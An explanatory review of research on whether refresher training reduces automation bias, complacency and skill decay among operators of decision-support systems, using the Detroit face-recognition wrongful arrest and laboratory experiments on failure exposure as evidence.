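# Does refresher training reduce operator error with automated decision-support systems?

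## What is refresher training, and which operator errors is it meant to reduce?

Refresher training, called recurrent training in aviation, is structured training that people repeat after they first qualify for a task, to restore or maintain their performance. Many of the people who take it, including pilots, doctors who prescribe on a computer and police image analysts, work with decision-support systems. This software gives an alert, diagnosis, ranking or recommendation, and a person then makes the decision. Employers often turn to retraining when staff accept wrong advice from the software or overlook a problem that it also missed. Few researchers have directly tested whether retraining reduces these errors.

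### A wrong match in Detroit

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following March the city's police asked the Michigan State Police to search for the thief's face with a matching system, a decision-support system that compares a face, fingerprint or other record with stored ones and proposes matches. King (2023) reconstructed the search in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, written for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom the police later arrested. Two algorithms searched about 49 million photographs, and each returned a candidate list, the ranked set of possible matches that the operator sees. Each list held 243 pictures. An expired driving-licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other. His newer licence photograph was in the same database but appeared on neither list. A separate FBI system returned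 no candidates.

The analyst chose Williams. She had recorded the quality of the store image as "poor", and she marked eight of the 13 facial features on her form as obstructed or not fully visible. Her supervisor received the two photographs without the rest of the list and approved the match four minutes later. A security contractor who had seen only the same footage then picked Williams out of a photo line-up, and a detective obtained a warrant. Police arrested Williams in January 2020. Four days later the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video.

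According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the ACLU, the civil-liberties organisation that represented Williams, the June 2024 settlement requires the city to train its police on face recognition and its dangers. The settlement also forbids an arrest unless independent evidence supports the match, so if wrongful arrests in Detroit fall, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the training.

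The problem has continued since that case. CBS News reports in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* that over a dozen wrongful arrests have been linked to the technology in recent years.

### The errors and their names

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own examination of the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces commission errors, in which operators follow automated advice that is wrong, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automated system did not report it.

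Researchers can measure the two kinds of error separately by making the software fail in different ways. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs on a computer whose safety alerts were sometimes correct, sometimes false and sometimes missing. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Some participants acted on the false alerts. When an alert was missing, participants missed 28.7% more of the prescribing errors than in a control condition with no alerts.

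Omission errors are easy to overlook in matching work because the famous cases are all false matches. Someone in Michigan could have made an omission error if they had taken the FBI system's empty result as proof that the thief had no photograph on file.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, finds that they mostly share the same elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performance suffers for it. The concept concerns how people monitor, whereas automation bias concerns how they decide, and in practice it can be hard to tell which one is at work. The supervisor in Michigan may have glanced at the match and waved it through. Or he or she may have studied two pictures hard for four minutes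 and been wrong. (Usage is loose, too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* counts failing to act on an accurate signal as an omission error, which is nearly the reverse of Mosier's sense, so error rates from different studies may not measure the same thing.)

Newer research on AI tends to describe operator errors as overreliance, which is accepting advice that one should reject, or underreliance, which is rejecting advice that one should accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance through what people did. They distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Participants who say after a training course that they trust the tool less have therefore not shown that they will accept less of its bad advice. How often they agree with the tool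 is also a poor measure, because someone who agrees with an accurate tool 95% of the time could be judging well or accepting its advice without checking it. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which is a weakness here because refreshers are for people who have already qualified.

### Why experience does not cure them

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and attributes such errors mainly to attention rather than inexperience.

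They found that complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Operators have little reason to watch a system that is nearly always right, so they turn to work that seems to need more attention. This does harm only on the rare occasion when the system fails and nobody is watching. They describe automation bias as partly a decision shortcut, but one that depends on similar attentional processes. An operator may never open the underlying evidence, or may look at it without taking it in, because they have already accepted the system's advice. In their model, every uneventful shift strengthens the habit of not checking, and a failure that the operator notices weakens it.

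This explains why seniority offers so little protection. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reader, a common safeguard, may not prevent it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and told some of them what an earlier judge had decided. Those who were told shifted their ratings towards that decision, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. A supervisor who receives a proposed match from a colleague is therefore exposed to much the same influence as an analyst who receives one from a machine.

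According to the review, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Taken literally, that would nearly rule out a benefit from refresher training, but it does not directly cover training that staff repeat over years, because the laboratory studies of that period typically trained people once, just before the task. Under the model, repetition might help. If noticing a failure weakens the habit of not checking, then failure exposure (training in which operators meet actual errors of the tool, rather than just being told that errors occur) should have some effect, and experiments have tested this. If uneventful work then rebuilds the habit, the effect should wear off and the training would have to be repeated.

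### What counts as a refresher

Initial training brings newcomers up to a standard, and refresher training is for people who once reached it. In *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, a review of medical training, Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019) distinguish three kinds of later training. Maintenance training consists of short, frequent sessions while the skill is still high. Booster training is less frequent and more intense, and comes when the skill has begun to wane. Refresher training is intensive retraining once competence has fallen to an unsatisfactory level. Ordinary workplaces use "refresher" for all three, which is reasonable because a yearly course for a whole department will include some people who have lost the skill and others who have not.

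This scheme is based on the idea of skill decay, the loss of trained performance over a period without practice. Researchers study it by retesting people after a retention interval, the time between the training and the later test. The idea fits resuscitation, which many clinicians seldom perform, better than it fits face analysis, where the analyst may use the matching system every day. The analyst is more likely to lose the ability to do the job without the system, through lack of practice. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, describe this kind of loss in the chemical industry, where automation and standard procedures leave workers fewer chances to apply critical skills. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, the habit of checking weakens for a different reason, the use of a reliable tool, so a course designed to restore a disused skill may not restore that habit.

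A one-off warning is not a refresher either, because it gives information without practice or a test of the reader's understanding. The Michigan report that named Williams stated in capitals that it was "not a positive identification" and did not establish probable cause for an arrest. The detective's warrant request nevertheless said, "Face recognition came back with a hit". King concludes that the Detroit detectives either ignored the warning or did not understand it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes similar behaviour in an early experiment, in which a fictitious algorithm labelled pairs of faces and was wrong on 20% of trials. Participants followed the labels even when the experimenters had told them not to.

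Everyday work, by contrast, gives operators plenty of practice but little reliable feedback. Ten months passed before anyone discovered that the analyst's decision was wrong, and most matches never get such a public check. Operators can work for years without learning their own error rates unless their employer mixes test cases with known answers into their normal work.

### Four things a refresher could change

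The most obvious target is skill at the underlying task, such as comparing two faces or reading a scan without help. Someone who can judge the evidence can check the system's advice against it, so better skill could plausibly reduce commission errors, omission errors and underreliance, provided that the person looks at the evidence. Skill helps less when the evidence is poor. King estimates that the store image had only 17 to 20 pixels between the suspect's eyes, too few to pick out uniquely identifying features, and even the best analyst could have done little with it except decline to name anyone.

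Knowing the tool's limits could also help operators avoid errors. The Michigan system seems to have had no effective minimum similarity for candidates, so it returned full lists however poor the resemblance. King points out that even a list of 243 different people that includes the right one is wrong about the other 242, or 99.6% of them, and if the right person is not in the database, it is wrong about everybody. A larger database makes this worse because it holds more lookalikes. Fingerprint examiners learned this from the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose print the FBI wrongly identified after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. He spent 14 days in custody and later received a formal apology, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog. In its review of the case, excerpted by the reference site Forensic Resources,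 the watchdog warns that searching an enormous database can turn up a "confusingly similar candidate print". An operator who knows this should make fewer commission errors. Knowing what the tool tends to miss could reduce omission errors, and knowing where it is strong could reduce underreliance.

Refresher training is also meant to build the habit of opening the original evidence even when the tool has already given an answer. Of the training's targets, this one relates most directly to complacency. It probably matters most for omission errors, because when the tool raises no alert, nothing else prompts the operator to look. The Detroit police department had its own unit of face recognition analysts, but according to King, nobody there compared the two photographs before the unit passed the lead to the detective.

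Finally, compliance with procedure concerns what people do after they get a result. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a suit in Kentucky by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. He alleges that the police department's own policy treated face recognition as a source of leads only, and that the detective failed to verify the identification. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports the same confusion in Florida, where police treated candidate results as probable cause. Better compliance would stop some commission errors from leading to arrests, but it would not make matches more accurate, and it would not reduce omission errors unless the procedure also required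 a search that did not depend on the tool.

A course can easily aim at the wrong one of the four. King observes that Detroit's trained analysts asked no critical questions about the lead, and suggests that they either did not understand how the technology produces false leads or were indifferent to the risk. Lessons on how face recognition works would help with a lack of understanding but do very little about indifference.

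### Better judgement or more caution?

If a refresher reduces false matches, the operators may have become better at telling faces apart, or they may only have become more reluctant to say "match". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, measures these two changes separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person tells matches from non-matches, and a d′ of zero means guessing. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person wants before saying "match". A c of zero favours neither answer, and a positive c means the person is reluctant to say "match".

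Both come from two observed rates. The hit rate H is the share of true matches that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-matches that the person wrongly accepts. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, rates above 50% become positive and rates below it negative. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

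Before training, an operator might accept 80% of true matches and 20% of non-matches. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. After training, the same operator might accept 69% of true matches and 12% of non-matches. Then z(0.69) is about 0.50 and z(0.12) is about −1.17, so d′ is about 1.67 and c is about 0.34. The table applies these rates to 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 are true matches.

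| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 12% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.34 |
| False matches (of 900 non-matches) | 180 | 108 |
| True matches missed (of 100) | 20 | 31 |

False matches fall by 40%, and the operator is no better at recognising faces than before. The whole gain comes from caution, and the price is 11 more missed matches. Overall accuracy is no guide to what happened. It rises from 80% to about 86% in this example, because non-matches are so common, but if half of the comparisons had been true matches the same change would have lowered it to 78.5%. (The formulas assume that the evidence for matches and for non-matches follows two normal curves of equal spread, which real data fit only roughly.)

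A police force may want more caution, because a false match can harm someone like Williams. At a border post or in a cancer clinic, missed cases could matter more than false alarms.

The same reasoning applies to advice. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that the human is often responsible for catching the algorithm's errors, yet the few experiments on such teams show that people lean towards its answer whether it is right or wrong. If accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, overreliance produces false alarms and underreliance produces misses. A refresher that only makes operators warier of the tool will reduce false alarms but increase misses, and a test containing only wrong advice will show only the improvement.

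## How fast do trained skills fade, and does a refresher restore them?

Automation takes over the routine part of a job, and people stop practising the skills they will need when it fails. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens in chemical plants, aviation and shipping. On a normal day, the software collects the information, proposes an action and may carry it out. The operator monitors the process and corrects small deviations, so those skills stay fresh. The operator has to diagnose a fault or run the process by hand only when the system fails, which may be years after learning how, and the gap is longer when the system is more reliable.

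Restarting a chemical plant is an example of a skill that few operators use often. In August 2017, the US Chemical Safety Board warned plants that had shut down for Hurricane Harvey to take special care during the restart, when a lot happens at once and staff run many normally automatic systems by hand (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019, *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*). Airline pilots have a similar problem with manual flying. In decision support, the equivalent is judging a case without a recommendation from the system.

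### Lost skill or lost access?

The "new theory of disuse", proposed by the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, holds that skills stay in long-term memory even when people can no longer perform them. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) takes this theory as the starting point for its experiments on refreshers. According to the theory, a skill's retrieval strength, or how easily someone can recall it at a given moment, falls because newer learning competes with the old and because cues from the original training are absent later. Recalling one thing often also makes related things harder to recall. If that is right, an operator who uses the tool every day may find the manual method harder to recall partly because the automated one comes so readily to mind.

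The theory fits experiments from 1905 onwards, cited in Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, in which people who had lost a physical skill needed far fewer attempts to regain it than to learn it. Tatel compares this to an adult who gets back on a bicycle after many years, wobbles, and is soon riding smoothly. A refresher can therefore be much shorter than the original course. But the first attempt after a long gap is still shaky, and in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest it may be the only one that matters.

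### How much people lose, and when

The most familiar figures come from Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. This was a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and its main analysis covered 178 results, most of them from laboratories. For each result they calculated an effect size:

d = (average score at the later test − average score straight after training) ÷ standard deviation

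The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. A negative d means people got worse. With a d of −1, someone who was average after training would fall to a level that 84% of the group had exceeded after training.

Tatel later repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but included only procedural skills, which the thesis defines as learned actions with a physical output. The table shows both sets of figures. Tatel's figures are for accuracy, and the one for the first week includes gaps of less than a day.

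| Retention interval | d, all skills (1998) | Number of results | d, procedural skills (rerun) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 | 3 | – | – |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
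| Over 365 days | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

In the 1998 figures, people seem to lose more in a fortnight than in a year, probably because researchers used different tasks at different intervals. Tatel notes that several of the older studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which they would forget quickly. Without such tasks, the loss in the first week nearly disappears, but the loss after six months is as large as before. The bottom rows are each based on only a handful of results, so their exact numbers are unreliable. Both columns support the broad claim that people who go more than six months without using a skill tend to lose a lot of it.

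*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the published version of the thesis, pooled far more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It also treated time as continuous instead of sorting the studies into bins. For each month without use, people lost another 0.08 of a standard deviation in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. They had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months on measures that mixed the two.

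In the thesis, training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, and the predicted loss after 12 months without use is 1.18, which leaves about a fifth of the gain. By this rough estimate, staff retrained every January in a skill they never otherwise used would have less than half of the benefit from mid-July until the next course.

This calculation is rough because the results vary widely around the average. In the thesis, gap length explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results between studies. Nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week, and only 29 of 493 were longer than six months. Tatel suspects that the true losses are larger, because many researchers gave people several attempts at the later test, so people relearned the skill while being tested. In 378 of the thesis's 1,352 results, people did better after the gap than before it.

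Accuracy also fell about 0.06 of a standard deviation less each month when people had some chance to perform the skill during the gap, even if only in an earlier test. This supports holding short, frequent sessions and testing staff between courses, since a test gives them a little practice.

These findings are harder to apply to people who read scans or compare faces. Tatel and Ackerman's figures are for skills with a physical component, and the thesis excludes tests in which people only have to recognise a right answer. Arthur and colleagues included mental tasks and found more decay in them than in physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75).

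The reviews disagree about how long judgement lasts. Researchers distinguish closed-loop tasks, which follow a fixed sequence to a definite end, from open-loop tasks such as problem-solving, which have no set end. Judging whether a recommendation is right is closer to an open-loop task. Klostermann and colleagues conclude that open-loop skills last longer. The 1998 meta-analysis unexpectedly found the reverse (−1.04 for open-loop tasks, −0.71 for closed-loop ones). Tatel found a reliable difference only on the mixed measures, where open-loop skills lasted longer. An employer cannot take a decay rate for judgement from any of these reviews.

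### Three refreshers on a simulated plant

Decay rates can help indicate when to retrain people, but not how to retrain them or whether retraining works. Frank and Kluge tested those two questions directly in three experiments, each with 80 engineering students at a German university. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order and at the right moments within three or four minutes. They also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

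The three experiments used different procedures. One had a fixed sequence of 13 steps. Another added a branch, so the last steps depended on a temperature reading. In the remaining experiment, students had to run a short second sequence alongside the main one whenever a tank passed a certain level.

Initial training took 120 minutes. Students explored the simulation, started the plant four times with a manual and then four times without it. Frank and Kluge dropped 14 of the 240 students, who never produced enough purified gas to count as trained. A week later three groups in each experiment had a refresher of about 30 minutes, while a control group had none:

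- **Practice:** four more start-ups, with the manual at hand.
- **Skill test:** a single start-up from memory, alone with the experimenter, after instructions saying that a small town's water supply depended on it.
- **Symbolic rehearsal:** exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a list, without running the plant.

After another week, everyone started the plant without help, and only the first attempt counted. The table shows mistakes as a share of the maximum possible, with the approximate number of mistakes in brackets.

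| | Fixed sequence (maximum 15) | Branching sequence (maximum 19) | Two sequences at once (maximum 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% (3.9) | 35% (6.7) | 35% (7.4) |
| Skill test | 39% (5.9) | 60% (11.4) | 48% (10.1) |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% (6.3) | 60% (11.4) | 43% (9.0) |
| No refresher | 53% (8.0) | 67% (12.7) | 64% (13.4) |
| Effect size (ηp²) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and those who practiced made fewer than those who took the skill test. In the branching task, however, the three refresher groups taken together did not do reliably better than the control group (p = 0.085), because only practice had much effect. Across the three experiments together, the effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.15, which psychologists usually call large. It measures the share of the variation in mistakes associated with a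 student's group, after allowing for how well students did in the initial training.

Practice did not restore the skill completely. In the fixed-sequence experiment, the practice group made 20% of the possible mistakes at the end of initial training and 26% in the final test. In the branching experiment, the practice group's error rate rose more, from 13% to 35%. These comparisons slightly overstate the decline, because the earlier figure comes from each student's best run and the later one from a first attempt. The control groups' error rates, measured the same way, rose from 11% to 53% in the fixed-sequence experiment and from 25% to 67% in the branching one.

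The comparison with the control group, however, is biased in favour of the refreshers. Students in the practice and skill-test groups had last run the plant one week before the final test, and those in the control group two weeks before. Some of the benefit may come from having run the plant more recently. How much would remain after three months is unknown, and Frank and Kluge limit their conclusions to gaps of a few weeks.

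Frank and Kluge chose the skill test because of the "testing effect", the finding that people remember material better after recalling it in a test than after studying it again. The effect did not appear in their study. They report a suggestion from colleagues that it applies to fixed material, such as texts, and is less likely in a task that keeps changing as one performs it. A simpler possible explanation is that the practice group ran the plant four times with the correct steps in front of them, while the test group ran it once without them. A fair trial of testing against practice would give both groups the same number of runs. Oddly, Frank and Kluge end by suggesting that the skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although they report that both refreshers took about 30 minutes.

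The study also measured how much purified gas students produced. On the branching task, those who had done symbolic rehearsal produced on average less than one litre in the final test, although all of them had produced at least 100 litres in training. Students who had taken the skill test produced 160 litres and those who had practised produced 106, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Symbolic rehearsal, in which students put the steps in order on a screen, evidently did little to help them carry out those steps under time pressure.

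The results for the side task, checking the tank, may be the most relevant to decision support, because Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency to competition between monitoring and other work, and these students had to monitor while busy with something else. In the fixed-sequence experiment, the practice group made 1.2 of the three checks on average and the control group made 0.3. The symbolic rehearsal group also made only 0.3, and it did not check the tank more often than the control group in either of the other experiments. Practice improved tank checking less consistently than it reduced mistakes. When students had to run two sequences at once, the three refresher groups together did no better at checking the tank than students who had no refresher.

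Stress seems to affect the same part of the job. Kluge and colleagues gave 76 students the fixed-sequence task and tested them two weeks later. Before the test, half went through a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of an unfriendly panel. The stressed students produced as much gas as the others but did worse at monitoring the tank. Students who had taken a refresher did better overall.

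### Spacing, and refreshers that people only watch

Trainers are often told to spread practice out. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) point out in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* that most of the evidence for this advice comes from simple movements and word lists. They tested the advice with a complicated naval warfare game in which players direct ships and aircraft against an enemy fleet. They trained 192 paid volunteers for about 17 hours, some within one week and others over two, and brought them back after eight weeks without play.

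The two-week group did slightly better on the mission that everyone had practised last, but spacing explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. Spacing made no difference on a new, harder mission. The researchers then retrained everyone over either two or four days and found no benefit from the longer schedule. Assignment to the groups was not fully random because it depended on people's schedules, though the groups started at about the same level. These results weakly support employers spreading out the initial course, but don't support spreading the refresher over a few more days.

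The same experiment included a refresher that would be familiar in many workplaces. During the eight weeks, nobody got any practice, but one group came in regularly to watch videos of about ten minutes each. Each video showed someone playing badly, explained the mistake and then showed a better way. Another group could watch the videos online, and the rest had no access to them.

The videos did not help on the familiar mission. On the new one, people who had watched them scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than people who had not, and they still had an advantage when they replayed it after retraining. The researchers had expected the videos to help most with unfamiliar situations, because comparing bad and good play makes trainees think about the principles behind it.

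Some of this advantage may be due to differences between the people who watched the videos and those who did not. Only 22 of the 76 people with optional access watched any, and they were more confident and more eager to master the game than the other 54. The researchers counted those 54 as having had no refresher, which put many of the less motivated people into the comparison group. An employer who makes a refresher optional should expect a similar split. Scores at the end of training were also a poor guide to scores eight weeks later, with a correlation of only 0.27, so passing a test at the end of a course is weak evidence of how someone will perform two months later.

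Klostermann and colleagues reviewed 58 studies published between 1972 and 2019 and concluded that even minor refreshers reduce the decay of complex mental skills. The gap in the experiments averaged 17 weeks and lasted up to three years. This was a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without pooling the results, so it does not estimate the size of the benefit.

Its findings about initial training may be more useful here. Drilling a task helped people to perform the same task later but not to handle a new one. Teaching them how the parts of a system interact helped with both, and so did letting them make errors, see the consequences and get feedback. Wrong advice from a decision-support system seldom looks the same twice, so a refresher that only repeats the standard case is likely to miss the cases that cause trouble. (The errors in that research were the trainees' own, which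 is not the same as meeting the errors of a tool.)

### From forgotten procedures to wrong advice

Research on skill decay applies most directly when a tool stops working. If a hospital's software goes down, the doctor knows she must read the scan alone, but she may no longer be able to. Practice beforehand should help, and she needs it more if she rarely reads scans without the software.

Wrong advice is a different problem because nobody tells the operator that it is wrong. In the plant experiments, the students knew what to do because the experimenter had asked them to start the plant, so they only had to remember how. An analyst shown a false match could remember everything from her course and still approve the match without checking it.

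Frank and Kluge's students were also all beginners with two hours of training, whereas refreshers are for staff who may have done the job for years. Klostermann and colleagues found that experience slows skill decay but doesn't stop it. This suggests that qualified staff lose less skill, so a refresher would have less to restore.

Klostermann and colleagues cite several studies in which people retained facts well even when their ability to carry out a procedure had declined. If the same holds for facts about a tool, such as the kinds of image it handles badly, then a yearly slide show on its limitations mostly repeats what staff already know. Staff may still fail to act on those facts for reasons other than forgetting.

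The tank-checking task comes closest to the habit that decision support requires. Students who practised on the running plant, with other work competing for their attention, generally monitored the tank better than those who rehearsed the steps on a screen. A refresher could reasonably follow the same approach, using real cases, the real system and a realistic workload. But the students only had to read a level and report it. They did not have to notice that a reading was wrong.

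## Can training make operators check automated advice?

Unlike the students who restarted the simulated plant, who could trust every reading on their screens, people in automation bias experiments use a decision-support system that is usually right but fails a few times. Psychologists count how many people notice the failures. Some have also varied the training people receive beforehand. They may explain the bias and tell people to check the system's advice, or use failure exposure, in which trainees see the tool go wrong. In the main experiments, people were learning to use the tool for the first time and were tested the same day, so the results concern initial training or a single exposure. Anything they suggest about refresher training is an inference.

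### Explaining the bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first measured how people did without special training. Eighty students flew a simplified aircraft on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button each time they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

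Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. They believed the aid could be wrong, and on average put its reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%. Their errors were more closely related to how they saw their own job. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44). If a course teaches only that the tool makes mistakes, staff may learn nothing that these students did not already believe.

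Students who used the aid still did better than those who worked without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84. Training therefore has to remove some of the new errors the aid introduces without losing that benefit.

Skitka then tried three kinds of training on 144 other students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. Everyone had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, which was the laboratory's normal training. They told the second group that they must check. They told the third group the same, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid them.

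Students with the normal training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those ordered to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had also heard about the bias followed 2.59, reliably fewer than either other group. The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with normal training, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for such a small addition to the training. But these students still followed wrong instructions 43% of the time. The report also doesn't include how many correct instructions they refused, so part of the improvement may have come from general wariness.

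The training had no effect on omission errors. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and about half missed at least one. A likely reason is that the students were busy with the joystick and nothing prompts people to look when the aid is silent, so even someone who understands the bias has no way of knowing when to check.

Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. The co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but they also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A colleague with no other duties might have caught more errors, but few workplaces can spare one. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published article on crews and solo performers, reports the same results for training and teamwork. The experimenters also added the word "Verify"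 to every instruction for half of the participants, but this made no difference. That is not very surprising, since the word appeared beside both right and wrong instructions.

These students were beginners with five minutes of practice, but Skitka's collaborators at NASA, including Kathleen Mosier, also found automation bias among pilots in a parallel flight-simulator study. All of the pilots flew in pairs, so the study could not show whether two pilots do better than one.

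Another option is longer training. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 non-pilots look for automation failures in a flight simulation while they also tracked a target and managed fuel. Everyone practised by hand for ten minutes, then trained with the automation for either 30 or 60 minutes. In their abstract, they report that consistently high reliability increased complacency, but they mention no effect of the extra half-hour. Longer training with a reliable tool could even make trainees check it less, because they spend the extra time watching it succeed.

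*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion fits omission errors better than commission errors. Skitka's training didn't eliminate commission errors either, but it reduced them by a third, which would matter to anyone affected by them.

### Seeing the tool miss a fault

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested failure exposure in several experiments with a simulator called AutoCAMS. The participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends what to do. Before accepting the diagnosis, the participant can check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading appears only when the participant clicks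 on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log shows which readings each person opened before deciding. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the simulator to compare being told about an aid's failures with experiencing them. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, and returned on another day to learn to use the aid. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised for an hour, with ten faults. The aid detected all ten for about half of the students and missed two for the rest. To make sure that the students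 in the second group noticed the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault they found and told them every 20 minutes how well they had done.

In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid handled most correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
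| Overlooked the tenth fault (aid's first miss in the test) | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the thirteenth fault (aid's second miss) | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis of the last fault | about 74% | about 74% |

The drop in omission errors from 80% to 18% is the largest training effect in these experiments, although the percentages represent only eight of ten people and two of 11. Skitka's explanation had not reduced omission errors at all. The drop may have happened because students who had experienced missed alarms kept checking the readings while the aid showed nothing wrong. In the log, they opened readings about a third more often than the others did at those times.

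By the thirteenth fault the two groups were alike, because the people who had only been warned had by then experienced a missed alarm too. They learned about as much from that one real failure as the others had learned from the practice session. The benefit of the training was therefore protection against the first miss. That is worthwhile when a first miss could kill someone, as it could on a spacecraft, or when operators would never find out that the tool had missed something and so couldn't learn from it.

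The missed alarms did not make students more careful about diagnoses. During the first nine faults of the test, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the aid's diagnoses. In a companion experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, some trainees met wrong diagnoses in practice instead. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid gave no alarm, a finding the researchers describe as exploratory. Trainees seem to have learned which function of the aid was unreliable and kept trusting the other. Bahner and colleagues consider this sensible, and recommend that training cover every function of a tool and the ways each can fail.

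The equal rates of commission errors are weaker evidence for this than they look, because every group had experienced missed alarms by the time the wrong diagnosis came at the very end. The students who had only been warned had met two, and the rest had met four. How the students checked the first nine diagnoses is better evidence, because the aid had not yet failed in the test, but with 23 people only a large difference would have shown up. Still, about three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis soon after seeing the aid miss two faults, so the misses had not made them suspicious of the tool in general.

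Students who made omission errors were also no more likely than the others to make a commission error. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) make a similar distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias. If the two kinds of error are also largely unrelated with other tools, a refresher that has face analysts study a series of false matches could make them better at rejecting a wrong candidate but no less ready to trust an empty candidate list.

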